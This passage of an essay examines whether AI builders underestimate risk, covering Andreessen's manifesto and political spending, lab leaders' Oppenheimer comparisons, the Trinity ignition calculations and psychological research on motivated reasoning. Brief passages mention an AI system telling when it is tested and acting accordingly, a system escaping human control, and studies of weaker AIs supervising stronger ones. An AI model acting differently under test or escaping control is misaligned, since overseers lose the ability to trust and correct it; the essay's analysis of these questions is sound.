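Effective accelerationists don't mind if intelligence leaves biological bodies behind, but Andreessen promises that humans will stay in charge. He writes that we "will always be the masters of technology" and that "all the machines work for us". He nevertheless puts the movement's two founders at the top of his list of patron saints. He also borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, though Land describes capitalism escaping human control and leaving humanity behind.

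Andreessen does not explain what would keep AI under human control. People have stayed in control of trains and microchips because these things can't form aims or outwit their owners. Whether we could also control a superintelligence is a main question in the dispute over existential risk, and he answers it with a statement of belief. His praise for Verdon and bayeslord doesn't necessarily mean he shares their post-humanism, since people often admire a writer's energy and ignore the metaphysics. But the founders of e/acc have at least considered a future in which humans are no longer in control.

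The "us" that machines work for has also become less clear. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, reports that on a podcast in May 2026 Andreessen bluntly explained why he considers AI superior to human workers. A month later, according to the summary of Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), he argued that AI would expand human capability, not replace it. Both claims could be true if AI replaces employees and makes their former employers and customers more capable, though the employees might not feel like masters.

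### Criticism in 2023

The most common complaint was that Andreessen asserts far more than he argues. Marcus objected in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees with him. Fortune (2023) called the piece a "tirade against collectivism, institutions, and risk management". A defender can reply that manifestos are meant to rouse people and aren't expected to survey the literature. James Pethokoukis, who interviewed Andreessen, writes in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with.

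Marcus's count is right, but not all 56 were cheerful about technology. Russell campaigned against nuclear weapons because he thought they could end the human race. The mathematician John von Neumann, another patron saint, published an essay in 1955 called *Can We Survive Technology?* Andreessen could have cited them to show that one can love technology and fear what it might do. Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, takes that position in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), where he calls himself a techno-optimist and adds that long-term optimism doesn't require ignoring the risks.

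In *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, Drezner places Andreessen among the "thought leaders", whose work is often accurate but already well established. He recommends finding the new claims and checking whether they are true. By that test, the manifesto's passages on growth and prices are mostly old and sound, and its promise of permanent human mastery most needs checking.

Andreessen's June essay had made a fuller argument about AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already written a rebuttal of it. Andreessen claimed in the essay that a machine can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. Patel did not think this removed the danger. A system doesn't need to be alive to pursue a goal that harms people, just as a chess program can take your queen without hating you. Andreessen had also complained that believers in AI risk offer no testable hypothesis. That is a fair demand,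 but the lack of a test so far doesn't show that the risk is small.

### Andreessen's politics since the manifesto

Andreessen has since taken his quarrel with regulators into politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, and they backed Donald Trump that summer. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 their firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, with $100 million. A super PAC is an American political fund that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

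The network's aims are milder than the manifesto's. It supports candidates who favour what it calls a "responsible national framework" for AI, according to The Next Web (2026), because the industry fears that fifty sets of state rules would slow it down and help China. This is an ordinary argument about regulation and doesn't depend on seeing builders as heroes. But if Congress blocked state AI laws without passing a serious law of its own, almost no rules would remain. The Senate has voted 99 to 1 against one attempt to freeze state AI laws.

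Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that Andreessen and Horowitz had given $116 million in the election cycle by November 2026, mainly to Republicans. The results were mixed. Of the 48 congressional candidates whom the Leading the Future network supported, 41 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but many of them held safe seats. The network also spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who designed New York's AI law. Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules and is partly funded by Amodei, supported 17 candidates, of whom 10 won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

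Andreessen, who urged builders to rebel against the status quo, now advises the president. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists him among the first members of Trump's science and technology council, alongside Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, argues that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access and power all along, and points to how offended they sounded in 2024 that President Biden wouldn't meet them. Their complaint fits that reading, but it also fits a wish for respect, since under Kruglanski's theory being turned away by a president is the kind of slight that would hurt.

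## Lab leaders who compare themselves with Oppenheimer and the Manhattan Project

The heroes in Andreessen's manifesto face no danger of their own making. Lab leaders who compare themselves with J. Robert Oppenheimer claim a place in history, but they also concede that their own work might end very badly. Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the result troubled him for the rest of his life.

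### The comparison from 2015 to 2026

Altman used the comparison before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, which he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Under his plan, a non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if it worked. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation", according to the court records in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The email is better evidence of Altman's motives than an interview because it was private, but he was pitching to a wealthy man who distrusted Google.

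A few days before that email, at a Royal Society conference in London, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but that really "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". A reporter overheard them and, in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), took the remark as an echo of Oppenheimer, who had said that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet". At the same event Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, called his company an "Apollo Program". With this comparison he could claim greatness without admitting any danger, because the moon landings were also a vast government project but few people remember them with guilt.

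Over dinner in 2019, Altman again invoked the Manhattan Project, telling a New York Times reporter that it had been on the scale of OpenAI, "the level of ambition we aspire to". The remark appeared in print in 2023, and Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023) repeated it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, while OpenAI had perhaps a hundred in 2019. In the same conversation, Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible". Oppenheimer's best-known line of this kind is about "the deep things in science", which he said people find because it was possible to find them. That is a much weaker claim than Altman's paraphrase, because a discovery about nature doesn't oblige anyone to build a machine.

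The comparison became common in 2023, when Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out. New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) reports that Altman had told reporters he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, and that he complained on Twitter that the film would not inspire children to become physicists. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, argued that July in a New York Times essay entitled "Our Oppenheimer Moment" that America should build AI weapons because its adversaries would not pause to debate them. Kevin Roose, who spent time at Anthropic that summer, reported that some employees compared themselves with Oppenheimer. Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had also become popular among AI researchers who feared what they were making.

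Hinton had left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He recalled that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about technical sweetness when people asked how he could work on something so risky, but he had stopped doing so. The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes what he told himself instead, which he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have".

In March 2024 the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, argued with Andreessen about whether companies should publish their AI systems for anyone to use. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) takes its headline from Khosla's question, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Andreessen took the comparison literally and replied that if AI were like the bomb in 1943, OpenAI would vet everyone from the chief executive to the cook, which it plainly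 did not. Security is a good test of sincerity, because people who really believed they were building something as dangerous as the bomb would protect it accordingly. But lax security could also mean that they believed it and that competition left them little time.

In July 2025 Altman told Theo Von that there are moments in science when a group of scientists look at their creation and ask "what have we done?" He then offered the transistor as a "less dramatic" parallel, according to Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project*. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 on the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, also likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Two months later Andreessen's firm, a16z, published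 an essay by Erik Torenberg that used the history of the bomb against Amodei's company.

### What a speaker gains from the comparison

Lab leaders use the comparison to claim that their work is important, to admit that it is dangerous, to argue that they must build it because someone else will if they don't, and to spread the blame in advance. Most of these remarks serve more than one of those purposes.

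| Remark | Importance | Danger | Necessity | Shared blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, 2015 | Yes | Implied | Yes, because of Google | Partly, since it will "happen anyway" |
| Hinton on discovery, 2015 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Altman on ambition, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Altman's paraphrase, 2019 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Karp, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of adversaries | No |
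| Anthropic employees, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Not in that remark | No |
| Hinton's "normal excuse", 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Khosla, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Implied | No |
| Altman to Von, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, among "a group of scientists" |

Pleading necessity is easy to confuse with sharing blame. A plea of necessity is a claim about what would happen if the speaker stopped, and it may be correct. Whether it justifies going ahead is part of weighing the case for accepting the risk. Sharing blame is a claim about responsibility, and Hinton is still the one who did his work even if a thousand other people would have done it.

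Admitting that a technology is dangerous can be a way of boasting, because only a very powerful technology could threaten the world. It seems more honest than an ordinary boast because it can hurt the speaker's interests. John von Neumann reportedly said of Oppenheimer that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. His remark is a poor general test of motives, because a builder who is sincerely worried would say much the same things as one who enjoys feeling historically important. What builders do about the danger is better evidence.

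Altman proposed a regulator for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear power and checks that states don't divert material to weapons. New York Magazine quoted critics of the proposal. The technology writer Jathan Sadowski suspected Altman of asking for an agency he knew nobody would create. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who assesses the safety of nuclear plants and drones, objected that limiting a technology's risks requires first defining precisely what it can do, and that Altman spoke only in generalities.

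### "Technically sweet" in context

Oppenheimer made his "technically sweet" remark under oath on 13 April 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) contains the transcript. He was charged, among other things, with obstructing the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than those dropped on Japan. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, he had chaired a committee of scientists who unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build the new bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

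Oppenheimer told the hearing that the committee had objected because its members disliked the weapon, not because they thought it couldn't be made. He then said that scientists who come across something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and leave the argument about its use until they have succeeded. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb, which he didn't think anybody had opposed making. He could not imagine that the 1949 report would have had the same tone if the committee had known about the much better design that emerged by early 1951.

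In context, the line is closer to an admission that a scientist's moral objections may weaken once the problem becomes interesting, though people who quote it often treat it as a rule or even a permission. Oppenheimer was also accused of delaying a weapon when he said it, so he had a strong reason to tell his judges that he would have supported a better design.

Oppenheimer gave a second explanation in the same testimony. He said that if the committee had had the later technical knowledge, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going "full steam" ahead. A design that works well for one country will probably work for its rival too. So he may have changed his mind partly because of a forecast about the Soviet Union, and not only because of the beauty of the physics.

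His own committee is also a counterexample to his remark. In 1949, before anyone had succeeded in making a hydrogen bomb, its members argued about whether to go ahead and advised against it. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. Oppenheimer testified that all the committee's later reports on the hydrogen bomb dealt only with how to get on with the work, and that "the moral and ethical and political issues" never came up again.

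The attraction of a sweet problem is also a different motive from the search for significance. A chess player can find a combination sweet in a game that nobody will ever hear of. When Hinton gave the pleasure of discovery as his real reason, he was describing curiosity, which would have kept him working even if he had thought his results would matter to only a few specialists. For most of his career, few people believed in neural networks.

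### The fear of setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might destroy all life on Earth. The heat of a fission bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and if their fusion released enough heat to fuse neighbouring nuclei, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

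Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a detailed calculation as report LA-602 in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gain is larger. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the most dangerous assumption. In one version, for instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide, at any energy.

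Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The authors found it disquieting that the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their lowest ratio of losses to gains, about 1.6. They also concluded, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach such temperatures. By their figures, heating enough air would take the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of perfectly burned bomb material, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. They still thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and had too little experimental support.

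The best-known number in the story is much less reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton, who told her that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, and gave a probability above which he would have stopped the project. Nautilus reports this threshold as three in a million and says the calculated risk was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the threshold as one in three million, a ninth as large. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, these thresholds correspond to roughly 6,900 and 770 expected deaths.

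Bethe denied that there had been any such risk. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he said he had been completely certain that the test would not ignite the air and had worried only that the bomb's initiator might fail. He had been more diplomatic when the public was anxious, calling the concern "very well taken" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and saying that scientists needed to examine it in great detail (Bethe, 1946). The two statements are compatible, since he could have been certain of the answer and still thought the question needed careful study.

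If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, Ruth's estimate of 10% for superintelligence is about 33,000 times higher. But her number is a judgement, whereas the Los Alamos physicists worked from a theory of what the fire would need to spread. A comparable calculation for AI would need a precisely defined event, such as a system permanently escaping human control. It would also need measurable quantities that determine whether the event can happen, and assumptions pessimistic enough that the true risk could only be lower.

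Nobody has such quantities for AI. Unlike nitrogen, an AI system may also be able to tell when it is being tested and act accordingly. In 2025 Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. He and three students at MIT studied games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. When the stronger AI was rated 400 points higher on the scale used in chess, the supervisor succeeded between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. This is a sensible start, but games are a far less secure basis for such a calculation than nuclear physics was for the earlier one.

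### Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

Most scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one. He resigned before the end of the year, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He later campaigned against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

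In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was plain curiosity about whether the bomb would work as calculated. These scientists thought the debate about its use should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. He was writing forty years later and had reason to remember his own choice kindly, but in 1954 Oppenheimer, who had stayed, had described almost exactly the same willingness to put off the debate.

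Scientists in Chicago, who had finished most of their part of the work and had more time to think, organised some opposition. In June 1945 a committee led by the chemist and physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, replied within days that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. Leo Szilard had helped start the project in 1939 by warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In July 1945 he collected about seventy signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had received public terms and refused them. The petition went through official channels and never reached Truman.

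These efforts didn't change how America used the bomb. They may have had more effect afterwards, when many of the same people campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy. The scientists were also divided. When Compton's laboratory polled 150 of its staff that July, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

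### Whether the scientists discounted the danger

The Manhattan Project scientists treated the physical danger and the political danger very differently. When they checked whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they used assumptions that exaggerated the risk rather than discounting it. If Bethe is right that they had ruled this out, they did not knowingly accept a serious chance of catastrophe.

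The danger of an arms race is a better example of knowing acceptance, at least for Oppenheimer. He said he firmly believed the new weapons would "put an end to major total wars", although it had always bothered him that this might happen through their use against cities. Helping to end world war could make anyone's work feel significant. But he was testifying nine years after Hiroshima, and this belief may have become more important to him once he had the bombing to justify.

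Many others seem to have thought very little about the political danger, or to have decided to think about it later. Badash (1986) studied reactions to the discovery of nuclear fission and asked why it "generated relatively little moral or ethical introspection". Postponing the question differs from discounting the danger. A physicist who plans to consider the consequences after the test has not judged that they will be good, so he has no low estimate of the danger to correct. Postponement can be just as dangerous, though, because by then the decision may belong to someone else.

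The record therefore only modestly supports the idea that a wish to matter blinds people to risk. Most of the scientists came because they feared Hitler, and they stayed largely because of curiosity and the war with Japan. Some surely also enjoyed making history, but the people who were there seldom gave that as their reason.

### Private companies and a general technology

A government at war paid for the Manhattan Project, kept it secret and owned the result. AI companies raise money from investors, sell to the public and compete with each other. Their staff may become rich if the work succeeds, as Altman's 2015 email promised. Altman seems to find this arrangement odd, and told New York Magazine he sympathised with the view that something like OpenAI "is supposed to be a government project". A researcher who leaves an AI company may give up a fortune in shares as well as the salary that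 a physicist gave up by leaving Los Alamos.

The technologies differ as well. The bomb had one use, while AI can help a doctor or an accountant, so far more people have a reason to want it, and stopping would mean giving up much more than it would have in 1944. The bomb was dangerous because it worked, whereas the worst fears about superintelligence concern a system that doesn't do what its makers want. And scientists at Los Alamos could treat one test in the desert as the moment of success, while AI companies release one system after another without any obvious point at which the argument about consequences should begin.

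Torenberg (2026) takes up the ownership question in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. He imagines that in 1945 a private company, the McBombalds Corporation, has built the bomb. Its chief executive, Oppenheimer, will let Truman have one only with a switch that disables it near cities, while the company keeps its own unrestricted arsenal. He is criticizing Anthropic, which was then refusing the American government some military uses of its AI. Torenberg argues that if Amodei is right that AI is comparable to a nuclear weapon, then elected governments should control it, and companies that want to withhold it must explain why they deserve that power more. He points out that in the real history, everyone took it for granted that the government would decide.

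Torenberg retells the scene in Nolan's film in which Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands and Truman replies that people care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. If control of AI passes to governments in the same way, builders who see themselves as Oppenheimer will have much less say over the future than they imagine. They could also bear less of the blame, although handing a weapon to someone else doesn't make its maker innocent.

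Torenberg is right that a company's good intentions are a poor substitute for public authority. His argument is weaker on the danger of losing control of AI, because a system that no one can control is no safer in a government's hands. His firm also invests in AI and defence companies, which gain when the military buys AI freely. He concludes too quickly that the choice is "no longer whether to build such weapons" but only whom to trust with them. Oppenheimer's committee met four years after Hiroshima, soon after a rival had tested its own atomic bomb, and its members still thought that whether to build the next weapon was an open question.

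## The case that the motive makes builders underestimate risk

The case that a wish to matter makes AI builders underestimate danger rests on a theory about how comforting ideas spread and on experiments on how people judge things they have a stake in. The Manhattan Project's history is poor evidence that the wish has this effect.

### Why reassuring ideas might spread among builders

The theory comes from Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay of October 2025. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread as people copy and alter them. The argument has six steps:

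1. Most people who advance AI know the basic argument for danger, which is that we have no obvious way to stay in control of minds much more powerful than ours.
2. They are speeding up the development of such minds anyway.
3. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, and hardly anyone sees themselves as a villain.
4. The clash causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's conduct.
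5. People constantly recombine ideas and pass them on. When many people share a discomfort, ideas that relieve it tend to spread, whether or not they are true.
6. Builders will therefore take up ideas on which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good.

Kulveit describes four other tensions that also affect people outside the laboratories: grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and the conflict between warnings about AI and centuries in which technology mostly made life better. He expects the pressure to grow as AGI approaches, and to be greatest among people socially close to those building it.

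Most of the essay is about successionism, which he considers false and dangerous but thinks is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. He also lists three popular and much milder ways. Each of the four would change a different part of the calculation Ruth did when she weighed her job offer, where *p* was the probability of catastrophe and *C* the loss if it happened.

| Comforting idea | Effect on Ruth's sum |
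|---|---|
| "The risk is not that high" | Lowers *p* |
| It is better that the good guys develop AGI | Compares her company with a more reckless rival, instead of with a world where nobody builds it |
| People have to be close to the work to make it safer | Lowers *p* by however much she personally contributes |
| AI would be a worthy heir to humanity | Lowers *C* |

Of the ways to ease this conflict, only believing that the risk is low requires discounting it. Ruth could tell herself that her employer is more careful than its rivals, and might be right, while still putting the risk at 10%. She could also resign, as Joseph Rotblat did. So even if every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that builders will find some way to feel better, which need not involve underestimating the danger.

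One reader of the essay doubted that successionists feel the conflict at all. He thought most of them assume that progress is good and never seriously consider the downside. Such people could still underestimate the risk, but not because doing so relieves dissonance.

### Whether dissonance changes beliefs

In the best-known dissonance experiment, which Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith published in 1959, students did a dull task and then told the next participant that it was fun. Those paid $1 to say so later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while students who had told no lie rated it −0.45. Students paid $20 hardly changed their minds. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas students who lied for $1 felt better if they decided that the task hadn't been so dull.

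Applied to AI, this result weakens the suspicion that today's engineers are fooling themselves. A very large salary is also a good reason to do something uncomfortable, so well-paid staff should have less need to change their beliefs than the researchers who joined OpenAI early for less money than its competitors offered.

Kunda (1990) reviews this and related research in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and points out that the changes in belief were usually modest. Students who endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but still opposed it. She also reports that by the 1980s most theorists had narrowed the theory. They held that dissonance arises only when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because this threatens their image of themselves as decent and intelligent. This narrower theory fits Ruth's position well.

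The predicted effect of free choice did not appear in the largest test so far. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) covered 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. One group of students wrote an essay in favour of raising tuition fees, against their own opinion, after the experimenters had stressed that the choice was theirs. A second group wrote the same essay with little choice, and a third chose to write about something neutral. If dissonance depends on free choice, the first group should have moved furthest towards the essay's position, but it moved no further than the second.

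Both groups did move further than the students who wrote a neutral essay. Willem Sleegers thought this tended to support the theory's core hypothesis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. But a simpler explanation is that people who spend time thinking of arguments for a position partly persuade themselves. An engineer who often explains to friends why her company's work is good could come to believe it this way without ever feeling guilty.

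Evidence from outside the laboratory is also in dispute. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, draws on research into military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies. The most famous failed prophecy is a small group's prediction of a flood in 1954. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger and two colleagues reported that members began eagerly seeking converts when the flood didn't come. Thomas Kelly, who examined newly opened archives, argued in 2025 that the group instead stopped recruiting and fell apart.

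A different kind of experiment has held up better. After choosing between two things they like about equally, people tend to rate the chosen one higher and the other lower. Part of this effect was a statistical artefact, but in 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies designed to avoid the problem and still found an average change of about 0.4 standard deviations. Ruth would probably like her job a little more for having accepted it. Liking a job isn't the same as thinking it safe, although the two may be connected.

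### Motivated reasoning

Another reader of Kulveit's essay noted that people want it to be true that they are heroes, and wondered how much of the argument would hold up if it relied on wishful thinking instead of memetics. The evidence for wishful thinking is better than the evidence for dissonance.

In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion search their memories and the evidence for support, without noticing that the search is one-sided. But they believe the conclusion "only to the extent that reason permits", which means they must be able to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer.

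One of her own experiments resembles what discounting would look like in an engineer. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably started with much the same beliefs about caffeine as women who consumed similar amounts. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor. The heavy consumers therefore seem to have been less convinced partly because they wanted the article to be wrong, and not just because they already doubted such claims.

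In a later experiment, Kunda and a colleague gave readers a detailed report of a medical study on caffeine. Those with reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated them lower, but they still rated the strong parts above the weak ones. An engineer with the same bias would read a paper on AI risk more critically than it deserved, but a very good paper could still persuade her.

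The bias can affect an estimate more when the evidence is vague. David Dunning and colleagues found that people are more likely to consider themselves above average on loosely defined traits, such as sensitivity, and less so when they have to use a specific definition. AI has no calculation like the one at Los Alamos, so a researcher can defend a risk estimate of 2% or 20% with respectable arguments. This is probably the best reason to expect builders to discount risk in AI in particular. But someone who wants a high estimate can use the same vagueness just as easily.

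Technical skill may not protect people from motivated reasoning. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, notes that expert scientists at least sometimes judge evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true, even when reasoning slowly and carefully. Having to answer to others helps more. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and stereotypes, but only if they learned of this requirement before they saw the evidence. A laboratory that wants honest risk estimates from its staff should therefore tell them at the start that outsiders will question their estimates.

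Some classic findings on motivated reasoning look weaker today. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence. Both sides criticised the study they disliked, and their views then moved further apart. But in three large survey experiments on similar questions, which Guess and Coppock published in 2020, people on both sides generally moved towards the evidence. If builders are like these people, strong evidence of danger should raise their estimates of risk, though perhaps not by enough.

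Wishes can also follow beliefs. Kunda cites a 1960 study in which William McGuire persuaded people that an event was likely, and they came to consider it more desirable. This could help explain why someone who thinks, as Richard Sutton does, that AI will inevitably succeed humanity might begin to welcome it. Her values would change, but she could still estimate the risk as she did before.

### How praise of benefits lowers judged risk

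An activity's benefits and risks are separate facts, and across real activities they may even rise together, since people rarely put up with something both dangerous and useless. Yet when asked, people tend to rate beneficial things as safe and risky things as useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggested that people base both judgments on a general good or bad feeling about the thing.

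To test this, they asked a little over 200 students at the University of Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read short texts that discussed only the risks of these technologies or only their benefits, and rated them again. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention any benefits. Students who read that a technology was very useful also tended to rate it as less risky. One would expect the same of an engineer who hears every day about the diseases that AI will cure.

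But individual answers were much less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts shifted the intended rating in only half of the 657 trials. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise didn't move.

Time to think also seems to weaken the effect. In a smaller experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. The correlation between perceived risk and benefit averaged −0.37 when students had about five seconds for each one, and −0.12 when they could take as long as they liked. AI researchers have had years to think about the risks of AI, so the effect may be weaker in them too.

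Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on the three technologies in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a preregistered study of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The link between judged risk and judged benefit held up, except that reading about low benefits did not raise judged risk. They warned that neither their results nor the original ones prove that feelings are responsible. People might instead reason that society wouldn't allow a technology unless its benefits outweighed its dangers, so one with great benefits is probably fairly safe. That inference is sensible for food preservatives, but less so for a system that nobody has built yet.

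If the effect extends to AI, knowingly accepting a risk is harder to distinguish from discounting it than it seemed from Ruth's arithmetic. Suppose her evidence supports a risk of 18%, and the appeal of making history has doubled the value she places on success from 10 points to 20. She should still refuse, because the expected gain is 0.82 × 20 = 16.4 and the expected loss is 18. But if her enthusiasm also lowers her estimate of the risk to 15%, the expected gain becomes 17 and the expected loss 15, so she joins. She would sincerely say that she saw the danger and accepted it, but this would be only partly true, because her estimate of the risk was lower than her evidence supports.

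That example is very different from the experiments, in which students read a paragraph and, a few minutes later, rated how "risky" they found familiar technologies. A drop of one point on a ten-point scale can't be converted into a change in the probability of extinction.

### Founders who overrate their own firms

Business founders are famously optimistic. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third put it at ten in ten. Only 39% gave a business like theirs a chance of seven in ten or better. Poorly prepared owners were just as confident as well-prepared ones.

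The survey took place after the owners had committed themselves, so we can't tell from it whether running a business made them optimistic or whether optimists are more likely to start one.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999) studied selection directly, with an experimental game. Groups of students decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of firms. The best-ranked entrants, up to that limit, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10, so the group would break even with five entrants too many. The ranking was random in some rounds and based on quiz or puzzle scores in others. More students entered when skill counted. When the recruiters had announced beforehand that skill would matter, so many entered that they lost money on average. They had correctly expected too many others to enter, but each expected to beat them. They forgot that the others had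 also volunteered because they thought they were good.

This resembles a race in which every company believes it is the careful one. Suppose three companies each put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if a competitor builds superintelligence first, but at 10% if they do. If the true figure is 20% for all of them, each has underestimated the risk of its own project by half. Yet all three could still accurately say in a survey that superintelligence in general carries a 20% risk. This overconfidence would make the argument "better that the good guys build it" attractive to every company.

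However, overrating one's own firm differs from underrating a danger to everyone. The owners in the 1988 survey misjudged their chances of commercial success, and they would have borne most of the losses from failure themselves. A founder who is too confident that his company will build superintelligence may even overestimate the risk, because the company can't cause a catastrophe with a superintelligence it fails to build.

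The overconfidence also depends on the task. Don Moore and Daylian Cain (2007) found that people enter contests too often when they are easy and too rarely when they are hard, because people notice their own difficulties more than other people's. Making a superintelligence safe is presumably very hard. If this result applies, founders should doubt that they can do it better than their competitors, but many don't appear to doubt it.

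### What people with a calling will sacrifice

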